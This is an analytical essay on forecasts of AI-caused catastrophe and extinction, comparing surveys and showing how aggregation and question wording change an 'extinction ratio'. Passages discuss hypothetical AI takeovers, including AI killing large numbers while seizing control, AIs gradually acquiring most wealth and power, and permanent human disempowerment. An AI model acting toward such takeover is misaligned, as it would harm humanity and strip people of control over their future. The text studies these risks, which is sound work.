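Without either assumption, the experts' figures are 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The tournament's AI experts, a different group, had given 0.35% and 5% in 2022. The 2026 figures are no higher, even though AI progressed faster in those four years than either of the tournament's groups had expected.

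The institute's summary of the wave contains no forecast of extinction, so LEAP supplies only the denominator of the extinction ratio. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a much smaller catastrophe by 2050, a single event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

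For 2050, the experts' probability of a catastrophe is about 3% of their probability of a major harm event. A catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, 16 million times the 50 deaths that are enough for a major harm event. Some participants thought that smaller disasters would prompt governments to impose safeguards before anything killed a tenth of humanity. On that view, a high chance of small disasters is partly a reason to expect fewer very large ones.

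To estimate how much of the total risk of catastrophe comes from AI, the institute divided each LEAP respondent's probability of an AI catastrophe by the same respondent's probability of a catastrophe from any cause, then took the median of these ratios. The median was 67% under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress. In the rapid scenario, dividing the median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 (10%) by the median for any catastrophe (15%) happens to give the same 67%. Taking the median of individual ratios would also be useful for extinction. It is unknown whether the shortcut of dividing the medians would work as well there, but anyone with each respondent's answers to both questions could quickly check.

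### Forecasts that start at a million deaths

Two other recent exercises estimate the probability of disasters that kill at least a million people, about 0.01% of humanity. Both give substantial probabilities for such disasters within five or ten years, but neither distinguishes disasters that kill a million people from those that kill everyone.

The larger one is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports three such rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They assumed that governments and companies would add no further AI safeguards.

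The risk with the highest expected severity was "dangerous capabilities", which covers AI systems that could cause mass harm through deception, weapons design, cyberattacks or spreading copies of themselves. On average, experts put 21.5 of their 100 points on the catastrophic level, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9 to 26.4. Individual opinions would span a wider range than this interval, which describes uncertainty about the panel's average.

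This study defines a catastrophe differently from the tournament. MIT FutureTech's published definitions put more than a million deaths and an "existential threat to humanity" in the same top level. Financial losses of $100 billion also qualify, as do a global collapse of democracy and a total surveillance state. If a risk could cause several types of harm, experts had to use the one with the highest level. Two experts may therefore have given the same 20 points while expecting very different outcomes, such as an expensive cyberattack and AI killing everyone.

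These thresholds are unequal when deaths are converted to dollars using the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per death avoided, a million deaths correspond to $10 trillion, which is 100 times the financial threshold. For LEAP's smaller event, fifty deaths correspond to $500 million, so the financial threshold is 200 times higher than the one for deaths. Neither study's forecasts show how many of the expected events would kill anyone. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, suggesting that an authoritarian regime nobody can remove might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

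An economist also can't add up the probabilities for the 24 risks to get a total for AI, because some of the risks overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could count both as a dangerous capability and under weapons and cyberattacks.

The point system is worth copying because the points must add up to 100, so an expert can't give a disaster of a given size a higher probability than all disasters at least that large. Metaculus doesn't enforce this consistency across its questions. If the levels were defined only by deaths, with boundaries at 10%, 50% and 95% of humanity and at extinction, the same exercise would yield an exceedance curve for each expert, including the part missing from the tournament.

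The other estimate is from Samotsvety, a small team of experienced forecasters. In 2024 its members estimated the chance of more than a million direct deaths in any single year of the next ten. Six of them gave probabilities for AI: 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The team took the geometric mean of the odds and converted it back to a probability, which gives 9.7%. The simple average is 17%.

One forecaster's notes show how they reached a number at the top of that range. They gave a 40% chance that AI far beyond human ability arrives within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths in a year if it does, and a 20% chance if it doesn't, which gives 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40. The 70% explicitly includes wars fought with AI as well as AI takeovers, and Samotsvety allowed one event to count under several causes. Much of the 9.7% may therefore come from wars that leave most of humanity alive.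 The forecasters' figure for war of any kind was 23%.

### Why the surveys of AI researchers give no ratio

The best-known surveys of machine-learning researchers come from the AI Impacts project, which has run them several times since 2016. They have far more respondents than the tournament but include no question about a catastrophe that kills a stated share of humanity.

In one question, researchers divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of AI that can do everything humans can: extremely good, on balance good, neutral, on balance bad and extremely bad. The questionnaire gives human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome, and the median for that category was 5% in 2022. Respondents could also have counted other outcomes there, such as a permanent dictatorship or a war that kills half of humanity, so the 5% may cover more than extinction. Adding the "on balance bad"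 category doesn't give the probability of a catastrophe either, since it might include mass unemployment without deaths.

Another question is about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. Growiec and Prettner's p(doom) combines the same two outcomes. The answers can't serve as the numerator of an extinction ratio, because people can lose control of their future without dying. An economist could still use them in a model with a single bad outcome, but couldn't tell from them how many people would survive.

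### All the thresholds together

The next table shows which parts of the severity scale each source covers. "Missing" means the source has no published forecast for that threshold. The Metaculus row for the latest values combines medians from October 2025 to June 2026.

| Forecasts | Deadline | Smaller event | About 10% of humanity or more | 95% or more | Extinction | Extinction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
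| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 2100 | 10% (1 million deaths) | 5% (1 billion deaths) | Missing | 5% | 100% |
| Metaculus, autumn 2024 | 2100 | Missing | 11% | 7.5% | Missing | None (68% for the 95% threshold) |
| Metaculus, latest values | 2100 | Missing | 9% | 2.6% | 2% | 23%, or 7% by the indirect route |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 2050 | 62% (50 deaths or $100 billion) | 2% | Missing | Missing | None |
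| LEAP experts, slow progress | 2100 | Missing | 2% | Missing | Missing | None |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 2100 | Missing | 10% | Missing | Missing | None |
| Delphi panel, dangerous capabilities, 2025 | 2030 | 21.5% (1 million deaths, $100 billion or other harm) | Missing | Missing | Missing | None |
| Samotsvety, 2024 | 2034 | 9.7% (1 million deaths in a year) | Missing | Missing | Missing | None |
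| AI Impacts surveys | Varies | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | None |

No source gives a forecast for the loss of half of humanity, or for any other threshold between about 15% and 95%. The latest Metaculus values cover the upper end best, but even they imply a probability of about 6% for AI catastrophes that kill between 10% and 95% of the population, with no breakdown within that range.

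An economist who wants to model rapid AI progress would naturally start with LEAP's 10% for 2100, the newest forecast for that case, and take an extinction ratio from another row. With Metaculus's indirect 7%, the probability of extinction is 0.7%. With the direct 23% it is 2.3%, and with the ratio from 2008 it is the full 10%. The highest result is about 14 times the lowest, although all three use the same probability of a catastrophe.

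The borrowed ratios don't assume rapid progress, and they might be higher if they did. A rough check is to compare how much assumptions about AI progress raise the probabilities of catastrophe and of extinction. LEAP experts' probability of a catastrophe by 2050 is 2% without a scenario and 5% with rapid progress, which is 2.5 times as high. In the tournament's follow-up survey, experts' probability of extinction by 2100 tripled, from 2% to 6%, when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. If both factors applied to the same people, the ratio would rise by a fifth, from 25% to 30% for the tournament experts. The two groups were considering different dates and different kinds of AI, so the ratio could easily rise by more than this, or fall.

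## Why the ratio changes with the question

Different surveys' questions rarely cover the same events, but an economist who applies an extinction ratio from one survey to another survey's probability of a catastrophe assumes that they do. The questions differ in what counts as the worst outcome, how quickly the deaths must occur, which disasters count as caused by AI and how respondents are asked to express very small numbers. Arithmetic can correct for a few of these differences. For the others, an economist can usually know at most whether they raise or lower the ratio.

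### What counts as the worst outcome

Researchers have asked forecasters about several outcomes that an economist might use as the numerator of the ratio.

| Outcome | Condition | Most people who could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, in the 2022 tournament | Fewer than 5,000 people remain by the deadline | 4,999 |
| Near-total loss, on Metaculus | The population falls by at least 95% within 25 years | About 400 million |
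| Existential catastrophe, in a 2023 follow-up to the tournament | Extinction, or a million years with fewer than 1 million people or a world economy under $1 trillion a year | About a billion, at incomes just under $1,000 a year |
| Permanent disempowerment | Humanity loses control of its future for good | Everyone |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as outcomes that can overlap but need separate arguments. An argument that AI could cause extinction has to explain why nobody would survive anywhere, even though people live in very different places and can adapt. Permanent disempowerment doesn't require a disaster, because people might hand over more and more decisions to AI until they have no realistic way to take them back.

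The extinction ratio cannot exceed 100%, but a ratio based on disempowerment can. A forecaster could, without contradiction, give a 10% probability to disempowerment and only 5% to AI killing a tenth of humanity. Dividing the first number by the second gives 200%, which cannot be a probability.

The ratio also depends on what counts as a "catastrophe" in the denominator. The Delphi study's definition also includes large financial losses. Its experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Dividing an extinction forecast by one of these probabilities would make extinction look like a small part of the danger, mainly because the denominator includes so many smaller events.

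### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The table's definition of existential catastrophe comes from an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on the 22 people who took part in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put AI-caused extinction below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The organisers expected them to put the probability of an existential catastrophe above 10%.

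For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and met in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups' forecasts of an existential catastrophe by 2100 stayed far apart. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

The organisers also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100.

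| AI-caused event | Concerned group | Sceptics | Concerned group's median as a multiple of the sceptics' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| More than 60% of people die within five years | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| First row divided by second | 62.5% | 12% | |

Unlike extinction ratios, the percentages in the last row are not conditional probabilities, because neither event contains the other. If AI killed 60% of humanity, more than three billion people would remain, and they might rebuild. An existential catastrophe could also happen without 60% of people dying in any five-year period, for example through a slow decline or a permanent economic collapse. A concerned participant who gave exactly the median answers could therefore put the chance of an existential catastrophe, if AI killed more than 60% of humanity, anywhere from zero to 62.5%. For a sceptic, the range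 is zero to 12%.

Even if the events were nested, 62.5% would not be comparable with the 25% from the tournament's AI experts. The denominator is smaller, because a disaster that kills 60% of humanity is less likely than one that kills 10%, and the numerator is larger, because it includes collapses that leave survivors. For a given person, both changes can only raise the ratio. Yet the sceptics' 12% is below the 18% from all the tournament's superforecasters, which suggests that these sceptics think killing everyone would be especially difficult.

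Rosenberg and colleagues offer several possible reasons why the sceptics thought mass death so much more likely than existential catastrophe. An AI might kill many people in pursuit of some other goal, people in remote places are hard to kill, and societies might respond effectively once a disaster is under way. But the groups' probabilities for the death of 60% of humanity still differed by a factor of 32, so most of their disagreement wasn't about whether a few people would survive.

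### Takeovers that leave many survivors

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Greenblatt expects that, if AI takes over, the economy will probably grow enormously and the AI will keep some humans alive. In that case, neither the population nor world output would fall low enough to meet the definition. Greenblatt estimates that the definition covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes we should expect from AI takeover.

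In one of Greenblatt's scenarios, AI kills hundreds of millions or billions of people while taking over, then leaves the survivors a tiny share of the world's resources, though enough to support a very large population. The tournament would count this takeover as a partial catastrophe if it killed more than a tenth of humanity. In another scenario, AIs gain legal rights and gradually acquire most wealth and power through peaceful competition. This outcome would not count in either the numerator or the denominator of an extinction ratio.

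Greenblatt's overall level of concern is similar to the concerned group's, but Greenblatt considers extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. If the probability of an extremely bad outcome is 20%, the probability of extinction is about 4%. An economist who cares about who controls the future would use the 20%, while one who counts deaths would use the 4% and add partial catastrophes separately. A growth model that treats takeover as the end of all human consumption would fit neither of Greenblatt's scenarios, because many people survive in both and could be well off.

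The organisers replied that they had wanted a broader definition but struggled to find clear criteria for a permanent dystopia or the loss of humanity's potential. Their concerned advisers thought extinction and unrecoverable collapse covered enough of the danger. Greenblatt acknowledged that the concerned group's 20% gives some support to that view. Still, one concerned participant lowered their forecast during the project after shifting some probability from existential catastrophe to takeover, though they may have been just as worried about AI as before.

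### Slow disasters and disasters with several causes

The tournament's five-year window excludes slow disasters. Suppose AI-related wars and shortages killed 1.5% of the population every year from 2040 onwards. They would kill about 7% in any five-year period, too few to count as a catastrophe, but about 60% of humanity by 2100, ignoring births. Excluding such disasters makes the ratio higher than it would be if the denominator included AI-caused mass death at any speed.

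The deadline has the opposite effect, because it excludes extinctions that are certain but unfinished. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between humanity losing the ability to reproduce and humanity dying out. If AI made everyone infertile in 2080, billions of people would still be alive in 2100. The tournament would not count this as an extinction, and perhaps not as a catastrophe either, since people would be dying of old age. An economist who values future generations would want to count it as a total loss.

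Attribution is harder to correct for. In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues imagined a war between great powers in the 2030s, fought with biological and nuclear weapons and made worse by automated weapons systems, that kills at least 600 million people. A toll of exactly 600 million, about 7.5% of humanity, would be below the tournament's threshold, but if the war killed a billion, forecasters could attribute it to AI, nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, or all three.

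War can also influence AI development. For example, Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that a major war could lead governments to invest heavily in AI, which might in turn make biological weapons easier to develop (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). A forecaster has to decide whether AI caused a resulting pandemic, and two people with identical expectations could decide differently.

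The tournament's superforecasters considered wars and pandemics more likely than an AI takeover to leave survivors. Their extinction ratio for nuclear weapons was only 2%. Excluding wars and pandemics from the AI question therefore raises the AI ratio. Suppose AI contributed to a quarter of the nuclear risk and superforecasters left that quarter out of their AI forecasts. Adding it back would raise their probability of an AI catastrophe from 2.13% to 3.13%, but their probability of extinction only from 0.38% to 0.40%, so the ratio would fall from 18% to 13%.

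A model of whether to develop AI should count only the danger that AI adds. If AI made a nuclear war a little deadlier, for example, only the extra deaths should count. None of the forecasts separates those deaths from the rest.

### Very small probabilities

People have little practice estimating probabilities as small as the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI-caused extinction, and the way researchers ask the question can affect the answers more than anything the respondents know about AI.

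Karger describes an experiment with several hundred members of the public, whom the institute recruited through Prolific, a survey platform. At first, their median probabilities were 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The institute later showed the same people examples of events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to state each risk as a "1-in-X" chance. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

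The AI estimate fell by a factor of 600,000. In a population of eight billion, that lowers the expected number of deaths from AI-caused extinction from 160 million to about 270. Changing the main input by that much would invalidate any economic argument for or against developing AI.

The experiment changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. In a follow-up, the institute removed the lowest examples, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. Karger suggests that these people may be badly calibrated, or may just be trying to say that the risk is very low. If they are just saying that the risk is very low, they don't mean "1 in 30 million" any more literally than "2%".

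Examples can also make estimates more accurate. During the interview, Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the correct answer at around 1 in 50,000. But deaths from lightning and stings are both well recorded, and nobody knows which examples would improve a forecast of extinction.

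As of 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute had not repeated the experiment with superforecasters or domain experts. In online comments, an employee of the institute guessed that the effect would be smaller for these groups, because experts had mostly formed their views beforehand and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that even an effect a hundred or a thousand times smaller would leave a large difference.

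The extinction ratio may change less with the question format than the probabilities it comes from. If a new format divided a person's answers for catastrophe and extinction by the same factor, the ratio would stay the same. In the public survey, AI's share of total extinction risk, calculated from the medians, was 40% (2/5) before the examples and 50% (15/30) after them, although both probabilities fell sharply. This is only weak evidence, because it compares two causes of extinction rather than two death tolls. A format could also change the ratio if it led people to choose the lowest available number for both death tolls, which would make their ratio 100%.

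Rounding affects the ratio more directly. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that US respondents' most common estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was about 1%, although the median was around 15%. Even a carefully chosen number may mean less than it seems to. Karger recounts that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said on a podcast that she had to be an optimist about extinction from AI, before putting the risk at about 15%.

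Suppose someone believes that the probability of a catastrophe is 3% and that of extinction is 0.3%, a ratio of 10%. If she answers in whole percentages, she has to give extinction either 0% or 1%, and her ratio becomes zero or 33%. Grilo found that some of the tournament's participants did answer zero. The sceptics' 1% in the adversarial collaboration may also be rounded. If the median sceptic believed 0.5% or 2%, the quotient would be 24% or 6% instead of 12%.

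People may also respond to how frightening a disaster sounds and largely ignore how many people it kills. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity, and they have mostly studied it by asking what people would pay to prevent a harm, not how probable they think the harm is. If it affects forecasts, people will give similar probabilities to the death of a tenth of humanity and the death of everyone, which makes the ratio too high.

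The tournament's superforecasters gave catastrophe more than five times the probability they gave extinction, so their answers depended at least partly on the death toll. But they answered both questions, and comparing the two may have prompted them to choose different numbers. A better test would randomly assign each forecaster a single death toll and compare the groups' answers.

### Asking for the ratio directly

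Researchers could also get the ratio directly, much as Metaculus does, by asking how likely it is that everyone dies if AI kills a tenth of humanity. Most people would probably give a number such as 10% or 40%, which is easier to think about than 0.38%. On Metaculus, the conditional questions imply a ratio of about 7%, while the separate forecasts imply 23%.

A consistent forecaster gives the same ratio whether she is asked for it directly or it is calculated from her two separate probabilities. If she puts a catastrophe at 12% and extinction at 3%, she can't also say that half of all catastrophes would end in extinction, because that implies an extinction probability of 6%. Rosenberg and colleagues dropped 13 conditional forecasts, 2% of the total, because they were logically incoherent. That is a small share, but coherent answers can still change with how the question is asked.

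One of their questions shows how unstable such answers can be. The organisers asked participants to imagine two separate events by 2030 in which AIs kill large and increasing numbers of people, and then to forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100. When the organisers suggested spending about ten minutes on the question, these events were among the strongest reasons for the concerned group to become more worried. When they asked for about an hour's work, the median concerned participant became less worried than before, with a forecast of 17%, though one person answered 90% and another 6%. Perhaps those who took longer thought more about how governments would react to the first disasters.

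Forecasters can also interpret a conditional question in two ways. They might imagine an AI catastrophe in today's world and ask whether the survivors would die too. Or they might treat the catastrophe as evidence that AI has become very capable and that safeguards have failed, which would make extinction more likely. Anyone who wants to multiply the answer by the probability of a catastrophe needs the second interpretation. Judging by their written reasons, most participants in the collaboration used it, but a survey that doesn't specify which one to use may collect a mixture.

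People also imagine different catastrophes. A sceptic may think of an AI-assisted war that barely passes the threshold, while a concerned researcher may think of a takeover. Both can answer correctly, since the ratio should reflect the kinds of catastrophe each person expects. So a direct ratio from one group can't simply be combined with another group's probability of a catastrophe.

Neither method is clearly better. The direct question avoids tiny numbers but may bring one vivid scenario to mind. Dividing one probability by the other cancels errors that affect both equally, but rounding can distort the result. Researchers could ask for both probabilities and the direct estimate, show each forecaster where her answers conflict, and let her revise whichever she trusts least.

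### Changes that reflect real beliefs about AI

Forecasters may expect AI that can kill everyone to arrive later than AI that can kill many people, so a ratio that rises with the date isn't necessarily a mistake.

The superforecasters' medians fit this explanation. Their probability of an AI catastrophe rose by about 0.036 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050, and by slightly less, about 0.028 points a year, between 2050 and 2100. The yearly increase in their probability of extinction grew almost fivefold from the first period to the second, from 0.0015 to 0.007 points. They seem to have expected AI catastrophes to become deadlier after 2050 but not more frequent.

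The adversarial collaboration also supports this. Participants estimated when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median estimate was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Yet both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical capabilities to do severe damage, and one argued that killing all humans would take a long time even after a very capable AI had turned against them.

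The groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a set of bad outcomes that included AI-caused extinction, a halving of the population and very low well-being. So the sceptics' forecasts for 2100 are low at least partly because they expect the worst dangers to come later. Because the set mixes extinction with outcomes that people survive, these forecasts can't show whether the ratio itself rises.

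Some of the rise in the superforecasters' AI ratio may have nothing to do with AI, since their nuclear ratio rises too. The probability of nuclear extinction they added per year nearly tripled after 2050. If that mostly reflects a habit of assigning higher yearly probabilities to distant dates, the same habit could explain much of the fivefold increase for AI. Beliefs about AI itself would then account for less than a doubling.

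Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking people to assume that AI able to outmatch humanity arrives in a given year, and to forecast catastrophe and extinction for the decades after it. The arrival of such AI explains the rise if the ratio stays the same whichever year they assume, but something else is involved if the ratio is still higher for later years.

Economists should match the ratio to the kind of AI in their model, not only to the date. Suppose a model assumes that AI replaces all human labour in the 2030s and gives a catastrophe a 2% probability. Applying the superforecasters' 4% ratio for 2050 gives a 0.08% probability of extinction. But most of them probably expected much weaker AI at that date. Their 25% ratio for the additional risk after 2050 may be closer to the ratio they would give for AI this capable. It gives a 0.5% probability of extinction, about six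 times as high.

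## Whose forecasts to use and how to combine them

An economist who has chosen a survey and a date must still combine dozens of people's answers into a few numbers. The tournament's organisers published medians, and most users take those. Other ways of averaging the same answers can give an extinction ratio several times as high.

### Three forecasters and their averages

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe and the probability of extinction by 2100. In the last three rows of the table, the ratio is the combined extinction probability divided by the combined catastrophe probability.

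| | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 0.4% | 40% |
| Ben | 4% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Cara | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| **Median** | 4% | 0.4% | 10% |
| **Mean** | 15% | 6.8% | 46% |
| **Geometric mean of odds** | 6.1% | 1.0% | 16% |

The median for catastrophe is Ben's answer, and the median for extinction is Ana's. Dividing the extinction median by the catastrophe median gives 10%, a ratio that none of the three believes. The median of their individual ratios is 40%. The tournament's 18% and 25% are also ratios of medians.

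Taking the median of the individual ratios causes a different problem. If an economist multiplies the median catastrophe forecast of 4% by the median ratio of 40%, the resulting probability of extinction is 1.6%, four times the group's median extinction forecast.

The Samotsvety team used the geometric mean of odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so Cara's 20% for extinction becomes 0.25. Multiplying the three people's odds for extinction gives about one in a million. The cube root of that is 0.01, which converts back to a probability of 1.0%.

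This method is very sensitive to tiny forecasts. If Ben lowered his extinction forecast from 0.1% to one in a billion, the median would stay the same and the mean would barely change, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.01% and the ratio to 0.16%. A single forecast of zero makes the result zero, and seven of the tournament's participants gave zero for AI extinction.

The geometric mean also gives inconsistent probabilities for a partial catastrophe. If the economist subtracts one geometric mean (1.0%) from the other (6.1%), the result is about 5.2% using unrounded figures. If the economist instead works out each person's probability of a partial catastrophe (0.6%, 3.9% and 20%) and then combines those, the result is 3.8%. With arithmetic means, both methods give 8.2%.

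### Expected mortality and the people with high estimates

If all three forecasters think that a partial catastrophe would kill half of humanity on average, expected mortality is 0.7% for Ana, about 2% for Ben and 30% for Cara, and the average is 10.9%. Calculating expected mortality from the mean probabilities, 15% and 6.8%, also gives 10.9%. The two methods always agree, because expected mortality is a sum of probabilities multiplied by severities, and the average of several sums is the sum of the averages. Using the medians instead gives 2.2%, and using the geometric means gives 3.6%.

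If the forecasters disagree about how deadly partial catastrophes would be, the economist has to calculate each forecaster's expected mortality and then average the results, because applying one average severity to the mean probabilities would no longer give the right total.

Cara contributes 92% of the group's expected mortality. If she halved both her answers, the group's figure would fall from 10.9% to 5.9%, but the medians would not change. Her ratio also dominates the ratio of means, because each forecaster's ratio is weighted by their probability of a catastrophe, and hers makes up 40 of the group's total of 45 percentage points. This weighting makes some sense, because someone who trusted all three forecasters equally and then saw a catastrophe happen would have good reason to think Cara had been right.

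The tournament's real forecasts are also lopsided. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report that the middle half of the AI experts' forecasts of extinction ran from 0.25% to 12%, with a median of 3%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more and another quarter gave between 3% and 12%, so the mean must be at least about 3.8%. It could be much higher if the top quarter went far above 12%.

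### When each average is the right one

The best rule for combining forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when common rules give the correct probability. A weighted mean is correct when one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. If Ana, Ben and Cara have incompatible theories of how AI will behave, one of which is true, an economist should average their probabilities, weighting each by how likely its theory is. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a person who knows nothing about a subject and hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another. The mean of the probabilities is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%.

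The geometric mean is exact in other situations. One is when every forecaster has exaggerated or understated the log of the odds by a common factor, and the errors cancel once the economist corrects for that factor. Another is when the forecasters have seen equally large samples of the same kind of data. It is hard to know whether either situation resembles a debate about superintelligence.

Sometimes the right combined forecast lies outside the range of the individual forecasts. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one flip come up heads, so both put the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the right combined forecast is also 2/3. If they saw different flips, they have seen two heads between them, and the right combined forecast is 3/4.

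For this reason forecasters often "extremize", which means pushing the combined forecast further from 50%, or towards zero for unlikely events. Multiplying the log of the combined odds by 1.5 would turn the geometric means in the example into 1.6% and 0.1%, and cut the extinction ratio from 16% to 6%. There is little justification for extremizing the tournament's forecasts, because participants had spent months reading one another's arguments and their evidence overlapped heavily. Also, if everyone starts from the belief that extinction is unlikely, extremizing counts that belief more than once.

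Simple accuracy tests may not reveal which rule is best. Tammet and colleagues show that rules can give quite different probabilities that fall on the same side of 50%, so a test that checks only whether the likelier outcome happened scores them equally. Every combined figure in the example is far below 50%, so such a test would not distinguish the rules there. Researchers would need many rare events with known outcomes and a score that depends on the exact probability.

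### One curve, many curves or a range

The simplest approach is to fit one severity curve to a group's medians. This requires only published numbers, and a few extreme answers can't change the curve much. If each person's answers are consistent, the group's median never rises as the threshold gets higher, so the result is a valid curve. But the curve may not match any one person's beliefs, and its expected mortality can be far below the group's average.

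An economist with the individual answers can instead fit a curve to each person's answers and average the curves. This keeps each person's two answers together, so Ben's low ratio stays attached to his 4%. It also preserves expected mortality. However, people like Cara largely determine the result, including the few who may have misread the question or mistyped a number.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used both approaches on forecasts of US economic growth. They asked each participant for a middle estimate, a low one (the 10th percentile) and a high one (the 90th). For growth to 2030 with rapid AI progress, the economists' median low and high estimates were 1.2% and 5.5% a year. When they fitted a distribution to each person's estimates and averaged the distributions, the low end stayed at 1.2% but the high end rose to 6.4%, because the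 average also includes the disagreement between people. They used medians for their main results, citing evidence that these may be more accurate, and averaged distributions to show how much people disagreed. That evidence is an imperfect guide for AI catastrophes, because their participants gave growth rates at fixed probabilities, while forecasters in the tournament gave probabilities at fixed death tolls.

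The third possibility is to run the economic model separately for superforecasters and experts. If partial catastrophes kill half of humanity on average, the median forecasts imply expected mortality of 1.3% for superforecasters and 7.5% for experts. Weighting the groups equally gives 4.4%, which neither group's forecasts support. Pooling all the forecasters is no more neutral, because the 88 superforecasters would outnumber the 30 AI experts almost three to one, a ratio that reflects only whom the organisers recruited.

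Reporting a range is more honest about the disagreement, but a government that has to set one safety budget needs a single figure. To get one, it has to weight the two groups' forecasts, and using only one group's gives the other's a weight of zero.

### Mixing forecasts for slow and rapid progress

Some forecasts depend on a scenario. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 LEAP survey, the median expert put an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. An economist combines such forecasts by multiplying each one by the probability of its scenario and adding the results. This is again a weighted mean, which fits well here because only one of the scenarios will happen.

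The scenarios must also cover every possibility. LEAP's published summary has no figure for moderate progress, which the economists surveyed by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues considered most likely. On average they gave slow progress 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. If x is the missing probability of a catastrophe under moderate progress, the total is

0.386 × 2% + 0.474 × x + 0.140 × 10% = 2.2% + 0.474x.

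If x is between 2% and 10%, the total is between 3.1% and 6.9%. The forecasts for 2050 help narrow this range because LEAP's experts gave an overall figure for that date, 2%, as well as 1% for slow progress and 5% for rapid. With the same weights, the missing 2050 figure is about 1.9%, roughly a quarter of the way from the slow forecast to the rapid one. If x is also a quarter of the way between the slow and rapid forecasts for 2100, it is 4% and the total is about 4.1%. This is a rough estimate, since it combines one group's scenario weights with another group's median forecasts.

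LEAP's percentages for its scenarios are predicted vote shares, not probabilities, so they can't serve as weights. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that the world most closely matched the rapid scenario, and 28% to choose the slow one. An expert who was certain that most panelists would choose the moderate scenario, but expected 30% to choose rapid, would answer 30% for rapid while giving it no chance of winning the vote. The institute first described these answers as probabilities, and corrected the wording after readers pointed out the problem.

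Combining extinction ratios across scenarios requires first averaging the probabilities of extinction and of catastrophe, weighted by scenario, and then dividing the first by the second. Suppose slow progress has a probability of 80% and a ratio of 5%, and rapid progress has a probability of 20% and a ratio of 25%. With LEAP's catastrophe probabilities of 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress, the combined probability of a catastrophe is 3.6%. The combined probability of extinction is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2.5% = 0.58%, so the overall ratio is 16%. Averaging the two ratios with the scenario weights gives only 9%, because it ignores that a catastrophe is itself evidence of rapid progress. The rapid scenario has only a 20% probability but accounts for more than half of the combined probability of catastrophe.

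### Forecasters' short-run record

One could try to choose between the tournament's groups by checking their earlier forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that occurred. The results include scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

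| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
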